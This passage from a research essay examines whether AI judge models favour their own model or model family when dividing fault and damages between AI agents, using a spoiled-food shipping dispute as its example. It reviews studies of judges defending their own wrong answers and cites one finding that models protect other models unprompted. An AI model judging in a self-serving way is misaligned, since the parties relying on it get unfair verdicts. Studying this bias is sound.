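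The newest Claude and GPT judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the result can't be assumed to hold for their successors. The method also assumes that judges and people have the same preferences apart from any favouritism. If Claude judges prefer a style that people don't care about, and Claude models write in that style, the regression counts that preference as family bias. Scoring answers separately also doesn't distinguish favour towards a judge's own family from dislike of outsiders, because a judge that marks down every outsider would appear to give lower scores overall.

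*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. The judges decided whether answers met specific criteria, some of which a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a test of computer code. The researchers compared how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met for models from its own family and for unrelated models. They report that judges favoured models from their own family even when the criteria were entirely objective.

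Their results on medical conversations are less clear. They compared each judge's scores, after subtracting the judge's general leniency, with a majority vote of five judges from different families. GPT-5 placed its sibling GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points below this reference on a 100-point scale, which was hardly more generous than the average of 2.0 points below from judges in other families. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku each scored the other within a point of the average from other families. Gemma 3 4B, a small and relatively inaccurate judge, showed the clearest favour, placing its two larger siblings 8.5 and 5.8 points above the reference. GPT-5 had also shown no favour towards its siblings when Ng and colleagues had it score the handling of customer complaints.

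The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, which come from more recent models, suggest the opposite. With names hidden, judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, and they don't separately estimate how much judges favoured the other model in their family.

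If the published figures are simple averages over the same questions, they allow a rough estimate of how much judges favoured their siblings' answers. Each family had two judges and two answers, so half of its rankings concerned the judge's own answer and half its sibling's. If judges had favoured only their own answers, by the 1.22 positions measured for own-answer bias, the family average would have been about 0.6. The actual average of 1.27 would mean that siblings' answers gained about 1.2 positions, nearly as much as the 1.4 or so that judges' own answers gained against the same outside judges. One or two families could still account for most of this effect.

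The two medical studies used different models, but their disagreement may also come partly from how they posed the question. Ansari and colleagues' judges ranked answers against one another, whereas Pombal and colleagues' judges checked each answer alone. In a separate comparison of methods, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably stronger when judges had to choose between two answers. Dividing fault between two agents also involves comparing them directly, so family favouritism might be closer to the level Ansari and colleagues found. Asking first whether each agent met a specific duty, such as checking a blank field, might reduce this favouritism.

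### Why a judge might favour its siblings

The best-supported explanation for this favouritism is that siblings' phrasing is familiar to the judge. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, as it reads. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probabilities that judges assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for siblings' answers and −1.38 for other families' answers, so judges assigned siblings' tokens about twice the probability on average.

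When the researchers added this likelihood to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, the family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116. The sibling's advantage in the odds of winning therefore shrank from about 35% to about 12%, but remained statistically significant.

The 61% fall in the coefficient doesn't show that familiar phrasing causes 61% of the favour. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change for mathematical reasons alone when a variable is added, and something else could make siblings' answers both more predictable and more appealing. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to predictability. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would vary the answers' predictability while keeping their quality the same.

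Shared training data could cause this favouritism, since models that learn from the same text tend to produce similar text. According to Pombal and colleagues, *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge can favour models trained on text it generated. If shared training data is the cause, defining a family by developer is too narrow, because a judge could also favour another company's model that learned from the judge's output.

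Some evidence also suggests that the developer matters less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judges made mistakes on the same questions. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. However, the judges were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and models could agree on that while differing in which prose they prefer.

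Models from the same developer may also share standards, having learned the same idea of a good answer or of how much checking a careful agent should do. A GPT judge might then excuse the shipping agent's failure to ask about the temperature because the judge would have considered the same booking acceptable. Shared standards could explain some of the favour that remains after controlling for likelihood, and rewriting the agent's messages would not remove them. They can't easily explain favour on objective criteria, because checking whether an answer contains a comma doesn't depend on the judge's standards.

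The remaining possibility is that the judge recognises models from its own family and favours them for that reason. A name label could trigger this, but without one the judge would have to identify the family from the text. The link with self-recognition that Pombal and colleagues found concerns a judge's own outputs, and Awuni and colleagues didn't test whether judges could recognise outputs from other models in their family. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models sometimes act to protect other models without being told to, and do so more when the other model has been cooperative, but its abstract reports no comparison by family.

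### Panels of judges from several families

When no human scores are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from different families. The panel must be balanced. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that had one judge from each family to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, and the outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons.

In the food case, suppose a fair judge would assign 60% of the fault to the shipping agent. A GPT judge that is lenient towards the shipping agent assigns it 50%, a Claude judge that is equally lenient towards the ordering agent assigns it 70%, and a Gemini judge assigns it 60%. The average is 60%. But if the Claude judge is impartial and also assigns 60%, the average falls to about 57%, which favours the shipping agent. The median is 60% in both cases. A simpler option is to exclude judges from either party's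 model family, although a judge could still have a hidden connection to one of the parties through its training data.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of judges from five model families on objective criteria. The vote reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as its members, but some bias remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, with less from the variety of families.

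A panel can cancel out favouritism without being much more accurate. Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven families, and people's majority answers served as the correct ones. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth only 2.2 independent votes. Keeping the best judge from each family reduced this to 1.9. The full panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main set of questions, and its best member 71.8%. On another set, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%.

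Even a unanimous panel was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of those questions may have been debatable, but independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never be wrong together. A single model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), students asked GPT-4.1 difficult science questions, repeating each one 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Running the same judge repeatedly on the food case could therefore make a poor verdict look certain.

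Another approach is to adjust each judge's ratings of the models towards the consensus of all the judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers and trained a small network to make this adjustment. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on a new set of 100 prompts. The adjustment helps weak judges most, and the researchers report that it can make well-calibrated ones slightly less accurate. If most of the judges share a bias, the adjustment can also spread it to the rest.

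Judges can agree more with each other while judging worse. The network normally takes into account how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. When the researchers removed that information, the judges agreed more closely than before, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value.

The unadjusted consensus of all ten judges did best, with a correlation of 0.89. The ratings combined judgements over many prompts, so individual mistakes could average out, which may explain the apparent conflict with Kohli's result, where a panel added little to its best member. A dispute over a spoiled shipment is a single case, closer to one of Kohli's questions. The two companies could identify the best judge only by testing candidates on cases where they already knew the cause.

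## Leniency that comes from shared errors

A GPT judge that would have made the same booking as the shipping agent may not classify that booking as a mistake. It would then assign less fault to its own model, and to any sibling model prone to the same error, without recognising either of them. It would be equally lenient toward a Claude agent that made the same booking.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that shared errors can produce favouritism even when the judge cannot recognise an author. They took 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and graded them against the answers of one model, the judge. No model read another's work. Each judge's answers inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had chosen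 it too. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

The same process penalises good work. Scores based on the judges' keys were too low for models more accurate than the judge, because a right answer counted as wrong whenever the judge had missed it. In a dispute, a judge that sees no need to ask about the temperature might blame an agent that did ask, if the delay caused a loss.

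### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. The researchers call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful when the judge's answer is wrong and the other is correct.

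Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to. When exactly one answer to a mathematics question was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time, compared with 55% across all comparisons. In general, stronger judges made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. This trend was weaker for programming.

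*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, because it found less bias in larger models. It measured how far each judge overstated its own win rate, using the combined verdict of three outside models as the standard of quality. The overstatement fell from 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

The two results are compatible because the second measure covers good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose a weak judge gives the worse answer in 50% of comparisons and wrongly favours its own answer in 40% of those cases, while a strong judge gives the worse answer in only 5% but wrongly favours its own in 86% of those cases. The weak judge then wrongly favours itself in 20% of all comparisons, and the strong judge in about 4%. The strong judge looks fairer overall but is more likely to defend a mistake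 when it makes one. In a dispute over fault, an agent has usually already made a mistake, so the rate of defending mistakes matters more.

Even the 86% figure doesn't show that Qwen2.5-72B favoured those answers because they were its own. A strong model fails mainly on hard questions, where it is also least able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. They start with questions where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that is also worse than the reference, and measure again:

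Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, reference) − s(x, third model's answer, reference)

Here *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the answer named first, averaged over both orders of presentation. The average of Δ over all questions is the judge's excess preference for its own bad answers. If a judge is merely poor at recognising bad answers, this average should be about zero.

These are some of the results, with the third models' figures calculated from the other two columns:

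| Judge | Task | Vote for own bad answer | Vote for a third model's bad answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | General knowledge | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Without the control, Qwen2.5-72B seems to favour its own wrong mathematics answers 54.1% of the time. But it would have voted for another model's wrong answer 34.1% of the time, so only 20 percentage points are specific to its own work. That excess is statistically significant, but it comes from only 20 wrong answers.

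Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reruns of four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. Only 51% of the original self-preference findings remained significant. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty.

Averages like this can hide a biased judge. For mathematics, the average reduction was about 99%, even though Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 20 points. Judges that preferred other models' wrong answers have reductions of more than 100%, which offset the smaller reductions of judges that still favoured their own.

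The baseline also depends on the two bad answers being equally bad. The GPT-4 result, from a rerun of the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, suggests that GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own. But the third models included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have lost to the reference but still been better than GPT-4's. Across all the experiments, the judges' and third models' win rates correlated at 0.85, so the matching seems to work better on average than it may have here.

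Part of the excess could still come from shared errors. Suppose the correct answer is 14, the judge answered 12 and a third model answered 15. If the judge reworks the problem and gets 12 again, it will accept its own answer and reject 15, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only third models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and programming, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no excess. Those three judges were favouring something in their own reasoning or wording, beyond the shared error.

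The third models sometimes included siblings of the judge. If judges favoured their siblings' bad answers as much as their own, excluding siblings should have increased the excess, but it made only a marginal difference. This is evidence against strong same-family favouritism in these judges, but it is weak because siblings may have supplied few of the answers.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the judges in that study date from 2024. Pombal and colleagues provide the best check on later models, although theirs are no longer the newest either. They showed judges a program and a test and asked whether the program would pass. On tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, and programs by its sibling GPT-oss-120B 12 times as often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratios were 1.8 for its own programs and 1.6 for its sibling's.

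A shared blind spot would produce this pattern. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the program, it may well misread it again when judging, and another model from the same family may misread it the same way.

The ratio of 20 probably exaggerates the problem. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so it rarely overrated other models' programs, and that small denominator inflates the ratio. A majority vote of five judges, only one of which was GPT-5, also passed GPT-5's failing programs 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models, so other judges seem to have found its mistakes hard to spot too.

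However, difficulty doesn't fully explain self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately the judges assessed them, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero only in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with models of similar ability, and one version of this comparison used only criteria that both models had failed. They report that these controls weakened self-preference in some cases but never eliminated it.

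Some of the evidence suggests that the leniency comes from recognition instead. Among nine open-weight judges, the ratio on the programming tests was 1.88 when the judge identified a program as its own and 0.72 when it did not. But a judge is probably most likely to recognise programs that it would write again, and it would also miss the flaws in those programs.

It is less clear whether stronger models still defend their mistakes more. Ansari and colleagues tested 2026 models on medical questions and found that a judge's bias did not rise or fall with the quality of its own answers. Those questions had no answer key, so the result can't separate legitimate from harmful self-preference.

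### Reasoning before judging

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and fell further in models trained to reason at length. Later results are mixed.

Roytburg and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with their baseline in five judges. On general knowledge, reasoning led four of the five to vote for their own wrong answers more often, but the excess over their rate of voting for other models' wrong answers fell for all five. On mathematics, the excess rose for three of the five, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. These changes are only rough estimates because the number of wrong answers differed greatly between the two versions.

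Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned when checking whether answers followed instructions. Moving from low to high effort changed GPT-5's ratio from 1.71 to 1.60 and Claude's from 1.56 to 1.63, well within the margin of error. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found some of the strongest self-preference in a reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and suggests that reasoning may reinforce a model's confidence in its own solutions. More reasoning can help a judge that knows enough to catch the mistake, but a judge with a false belief about how shipping works may just argue from that belief at greater length.

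The reasoning in the case file can also mislead a judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models accepted their own answers about as often as when they acted as outside judges, but the rate depended on whether they could see the reasoning behind the answer. If the shipping agent's log contains a plausible argument that a blank field means ordinary transport, a judge might accept it whichever model wrote it, much as Arslan's auditor adopted the agents' wrong suggestions.

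### Matching errors in a fault case

To apply the baseline to fault, an experimenter first has to find cases that the judge itself gets wrong. In the food case, that means giving the judge model the shipping agent's task in a fresh session and seeing whether it books an unrefrigerated truck without asking. For each such case, the experimenter pairs a mistake by the judge's own model with an equally serious one by an unrelated model, keeping the loss and the other agent's conduct the same. Then:

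own-model leniency = average of (fault share for the unrelated model's mistake − fault share for the own model's mistake)

Suppose experts put 60% of the fault on the shipping agent. The judge assigns it 45% when the agent runs on the judge's own model and 48% when it runs on an unrelated one. The first figure is 15 points too low, but 12 of those points come from underrating the mistake whichever model makes it, and only three come from own-model leniency. Comparing 45% with 60% alone would overstate that leniency by a factor of five.

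Another check is to look only at cases that the judge handles correctly. Leniency from shared errors should mostly disappear there, while leniency based on recognising its own model could remain.

If the judge model knows that the food spoiled, it should catch some of the errors it shares with the agent, particularly about what caused the loss. The spoilage doesn't settle whether the agent should have asked about the temperature, so a shared blind spot is more likely to affect that judgement.

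### Whether the cause of the leniency matters

The cause of the leniency may not matter to the retailer. If the carrier should bear 60% of the fault and the judge assigns it 45%, the retailer receives $4,500 instead of $6,000, even if the judge would have excused another company's model too. Shared errors can also favour one side consistently, because an agent that runs on the judge's own model is especially likely to make the mistakes the judge can't detect.

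A shared blind spot can benefit either company. If the retailer's Claude agent later makes the same kind of mistake, the GPT judge will excuse the retailer too. Own-model leniency, by contrast, favours the carrier for as long as its agent runs on the judge's model.

The remedies also differ, because a judge that misses an error in a booking will still miss it after the names are redacted.

Choosing a judge from another developer may not help much either. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by only about two percentage points on one set of questions and seven on another. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. Even a different type of judge may make the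 same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge called a decision model, although disagreement among the human raters may account for some of these errors.

Giving the judge the correct answer addresses the blind spot more directly. The two companies could agree in advance that a shipping agent must ask about any blank temperature field on a food order. The judge would then only have to check whether the agent asked, without relying on its own idea of a careful booking.

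The programming results from Pombal and colleagues suggest a limit to this approach. Their judges were given the exact test but still passed programs that failed it, because they had to work out what each program would do. Running the programs would have shown which ones failed. Similarly, an agreed rule is most useful when the log plainly shows whether the agent followed it. A log can show whether an agent asked about blank fields, as a rule might require, but a rule that it must take reasonable care would leave the judge to fall back on its own habits.

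## How a biased fault share changes compensation

Four points of leniency can be worth a few hundred dollars or an entire claim, depending on the rule that converts fault shares into money. Nguyen and colleagues, whose mock-juror study compares several American rules, describe two that matter when one company claims from another. Under comparative negligence, the proportional rule, the claimant's own share of the fault comes off its compensation. If the loss is L and the claimant's share is f, then

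award = L × (1 − f)

Modified comparative negligence uses the same formula until the claimant's share of fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%, at which point the claimant gets nothing. A claimant with exactly half the fault therefore gets nothing under a 50% threshold but recovers half their damages under a 51% threshold.

Suppose the retailer claims its $10,000 before a Claude judge from the same model family as the retailer's ordering agent. A fair judge would assign the ordering agent 52% of the fault, but this one leniently assigns it 48%.

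| Retailer's share | Proportional rule | Barred above 50% | Barred at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | $4,800 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 48% | $5,200 | $5,200 | $5,200 |

The leniency adds $400 to the award under the proportional rule and $5,200 under either bar. A GPT judge equally lenient towards the carrier's agent could reduce a fair award of $5,200 to nothing.

A bar makes leniency more expensive only in some cases. If the retailer's fair share is 70%, four points of leniency make no difference, because the retailer gets nothing either way. If fair shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four points of leniency towards the claimant would raise the average award by about $400 under either rule. But under a bar, just over half of that increase would come from the 4% of cases where the fair share is between 50% and 54%.

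Real fault findings may well cluster near the threshold. The paired agents in Okada and colleagues' game usually chose an equal split, and a judge model with the same habit would often assign each side exactly 50% of the fault. At that share, a $5,000 difference in compensation depends on whether the rule bars recovery at 50% or only above it.

Another threshold can apply when a third company is involved. Joint and several liability lets a claimant recover everything it is owed from any one defendant, but some states apply it only to a defendant with more than half of the fault. Suppose a blameless retailer is owed $10,000, the carrier has 52% of the fault, and a bankrupt warehouse has the rest. The carrier then owes the full $10,000. If the carrier's share were 48%, it would owe only $4,800, and the retailer would bear the warehouse's $5,200.

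### Who answers for the agent's share

Since an AI system cannot be a party, its share must count against someone else. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, a person legally responsible for someone else's wrongdoing, such as an employer, is "liable for the entire share of comparative responsibility assigned to the other" (quoted in Nguyen et al.). Applying this rule to an AI agent means treating the agent like an employee, which Nguyen and colleagues present as one reasonable position among several.

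In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

The retailer could cross a threshold in the same way. If the judge put 12% of the fault on the retailer for setting up its agent carelessly and 40% on the agent, the retailer would be responsible for 52%. Leniency towards the agent would be enough to bring that total below the threshold and save the claim, even if the judge assessed the retailer's own fault fairly.

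Companies can also set their own rule by contract. If the retailer and the carrier adopted the proportional rule in the contract that appoints the judge model, a four-point bias could move at most $400 of a $10,000 loss.

### Where mock jurors moved the system's share

The 199 participants in the mock-juror study each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the loss of business data. In the data-loss case, which is the closest to the spoiled-food case, an AI system deleted files without checking with anyone, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

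Participants first learned a simplified test of legal fault, which covered lack of care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. They then divided the fault, and assigned some of it to the AI system in 97 of the 389 usable records. They did so in 40% of the manuscript records and 37% of the data-loss records, but in 16% of the kidnapping records and 10% of the weight-loss records. In the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, the company that deployed the system had played no part in causing the harm.

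In the second round, the system was no longer an option. Three participants had given identical answers about the manuscript in the first round, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the system. They moved the system's 15% in different ways, shown here with the award each would produce on a $10,000 loss under the proportional rule:

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Award |
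|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $9,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $8,800 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $7,500 |

The first participant gave the system's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third moved the system's share and part of the deployer's onto the victim and the user.

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it ends up with the victim or the user. If the deployer should absorb all of this blame, it leaked in 71 of 97 records (73%), going to the victim in 23, the user in 31 and both in 17. If scaling up the shares in proportion is also acceptable, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The higher figure applies where the law makes the deployer liable for its system, because even the second participant's answer then costs the victim $200.

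In a dispute between two companies, the method used to handle their agents' shares of fault can affect compensation more than any leniency by the judge. Suppose a judge model assigns 42% of the fault to the retailer's ordering agent, 10% to the retailer, 18% to the carrier's shipping agent and 30% to the carrier. If each company is responsible for its agent's fault, the retailer's share is 52%. If the judge instead drops the agents and rescales the remaining 40 points, the retailer's share is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and its award under the proportional rule rises from $4,800 to $7,500. An experimenter who let the judge choose the method could mistake this increase for favouritism.

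### How the jurors responded to the threshold

Before the third round, a third of the participants learned only proportional rules, and the rest learned one rule with a threshold. This was to test whether people who could see the payment would adjust the facts so that the victim would receive it.

Participants who had learned a threshold rule moved across the threshold in only 10 of 258 records (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 comparison records (2.3%). With all four threshold rules combined, participants who knew the rule were 3.9 percentage points more likely to finish on the side that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. For the rule that bars a victim with 50% or more of the fault, the estimate was 4.7 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 12.5), so a moderately large effect remains possible.

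The low overall rate also includes many people who had no reason to change their answer. Among participants who learned about the 50% bar, 27 of 69 records put the victim's share of fault between 50% and 70% in the second round. Three of those 27 then dropped below 50%. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

That small change would have been worth thousands of dollars to the victim, and the explanation gave no reason for it. Others who crossed a threshold offered new arguments about the facts or assumed something that wasn't in the case description. According to Nguyen and colleagues, none of them acknowledged the rule or its effect on the payment. This is a reason not to rely on a judge's written explanation to reveal a bias, although these few crossings can't show what motivated anyone.

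### What carries over to models

These judges were people, so the percentages don't apply to models. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) had models rate criminal evidence while playing jurors with the same demographic profiles as real participants. On a ten-point scale, the models' errors averaged 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The human jurors differed from their own group's average by 2.03 points. On average, Claude rated the evidence 2.34 points too weak, and Gemini rated it 0.81 points too strong.

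Researchers have already rerun a human mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors*. According to NYU Shanghai's summary of the study, *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than people and had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty. Nguyen and colleagues' three-round procedure would also work with a judge model. The judge would first assign fault to every party, including the agents, then to the companies alone, and then to the companies again with the payment rule stated. Comparing the rounds would show at which point the judge's treatment of its own model changes.

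Running all three rounds in one conversation would be risky, however. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. Both the order of the passages and a request for a rating halfway through affected GPT-4o's final rating of guilt. GPT-5.2 showed weaker versions of both effects, and better prompts didn't reliably remove them. The model's first division of fault would also remain in the conversation, which might make the model stick to it in later rounds. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't make their participants forget the earlier rounds, but an experimenter can give a model each round in a fresh session.

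### A lower share and a lower award

A judge model can reduce what the carrier pays by lowering the carrier's fault share or by awarding less at the same share. These invented verdicts use the proportional rule and assume that the carrier's fair share is 60%:

| Judge | Carrier's share | Award | Lost through the share | Lost through the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 60% | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
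| Lenient about fault | 50% | $5,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Lenient about remedy | 60% | $5,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Lenient about both | 50% | $4,500 | $1,000 | $500 |

The second and third judges award the same sum, but only the third is biased about the remedy. The second judge awarded exactly what its own finding required, so its mistake was complete before it considered money. To measure bias about the remedy, one has to compare the award with the sum that follows from the judge's own share:

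remedy shortfall = (judge's share for the carrier × loss) − award

A judge that sets compensation too low when it finds itself or a related model at fault may be lenient towards all defendants rather than showing favouritism. If so, the shortfall would be the same when an unrelated model was responsible.

Bias in the fault share and bias in the remedy need different fixes. If the judge model reports only a fault share and a calculator works out the payment, bias about the remedy can't affect the payment, but bias in the share still can. This works for the spoiled food because an invoice fixes the loss at $10,000. If the retailer also claimed for lost customers, the judge would have to estimate their value, and it could be lenient by setting a low figure without changing the fault share or departing from the formula.

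If a rule bars compensation for a party that is mostly at fault, a judge can raise the retailer's share from 49% to 51% so that the carrier pays nothing. The intended payout then biases the fault share. Asking for the share before stating the rule makes this harder, at least if the judge doesn't already assume such a bar.

Research on health care gives some reason to expect that models' judgements of responsibility won't match the consequences they impose. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged patients whose behaviour, such as smoking or drinking, had contributed to their illness. They assessed the patients' responsibility much as people did, with reasoning models matching people especially closely, but were much less willing to assign fault or act on their assessment. The same reluctance in a damages case might produce a normal fault share and a low award. But the models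 in the study were lenient towards human patients, so this seems to be general leniency and can't be evidence that models favour other models.

### How accurately models set sums

In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of models on discretionary awards. They collected 14,575 judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and tested models on the 2,897 most recent. The models had to predict the compensation for harm such as suffering and humiliation, which the court sets without a formula.

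Guessing the median award from the earlier judgments in every case gave an average error of about €11,000, and always guessing zero gave €11,700. The best prompted language model, Qwen3.5-9B, had an average error of €10,800, lower than that of larger models including GPT-5.4. A conventional statistical model using a list of case features had the lowest error, at €9,900. A few very large awards strongly affect these averages, but all the methods were also poor at identifying cases where the court had awarded nothing.

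A judge model would need help valuing anything without a price. A large error in such a valuation isn't itself a bias, because it may favour either party, but it makes a bias easy to miss.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, scored fault and money separately. Models decided 100 real Chinese civil cases, either directly from the facts or after a simulated trial in which other models argued for each side. Another model call compared each judgment with the real one, and higher scores mean closer agreement:

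| Judge model | Liability, from facts | Liability, after trial | Sums, from facts | Sums, after trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.44 | 5.86 | 4.45 | 4.47 |
| DeepSeek | 5.26 | 5.71 | 3.77 | 4.21 |
| GLM | 5.55 | 5.96 | 4.15 | 4.45 |

All three judges scored lower on setting compensation sums than on deciding who was liable and for what share of the fault. With Kimi-K2.5 as judge, the trial improved the liability score by 0.42 but barely changed the score for sums, so judging fault better doesn't guarantee a better award. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since it is easier to mark down a wrong number than a debatable division of responsibility. Kimi-K2.5 also scored all the judgments, including its own, which makes comparisons between the judges less reliable than the comparison between liability and sums.

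In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude models set prison sentences for two fictional crimes, and their sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges. Models may be similarly consistent when they set damages, but consistent answers can still be wrong, as GPT-4.1's often were in Ding's study.

Judge models may also put different prices on the same harm. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested six models with offers of €0.10 to €1,000 for putting up with inconveniences such as waiting or going hungry. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models consistently accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more for the same discomfort. If a Claude judge awards the retailer more than a Gemini judge does, it may simply put a higher price on the harm. Measuring leniency therefore means comparing the same judge's awards against models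 from its own family with its awards against other models.

The sum the retailer claims could pull the award towards it, as any number mentioned beforehand can pull an estimate. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), higher starting numbers generally raised the estimates of six small, old models, though by very different amounts and with occasional reversals. Pu and colleagues withheld the sums applicants had claimed, so their results can't show whether those sums affect models' awards. A claim for $15,000 might produce a higher award than a claim for $10,000 on the same evidence, so any comparison between responsible models has to use the same claimed sum.

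Evidence on whether it matters that the wrongdoer is an AI system comes mainly from studies of people's judgments, and concerns responsibility more than money. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants in total judged mistakes made by a team of two processing bank loans. Participants rated a human team member as 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems have less freedom to act. These ratings of one person's responsibility don't convert directly into fault shares, but a shift of that size would easily move a party over the threshold that the retailer missed by two points.

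No known study has had a language model set damages while changing only which model was responsible. The wrongdoer in Pu and colleagues' cases is always a state. Ng and colleagues' judges only graded remedies that the service agents had already offered.

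## An experiment to detect own-model and same-family leniency

This section proposes an experiment that nobody seems to have run. It borrows from earlier studies to test for own-model and same-family leniency, both in fault shares and in awards. The two main judges are a GPT model and a Claude model. A Gemini model serves as an outside judge of the same cases.

### Cases with a known cause

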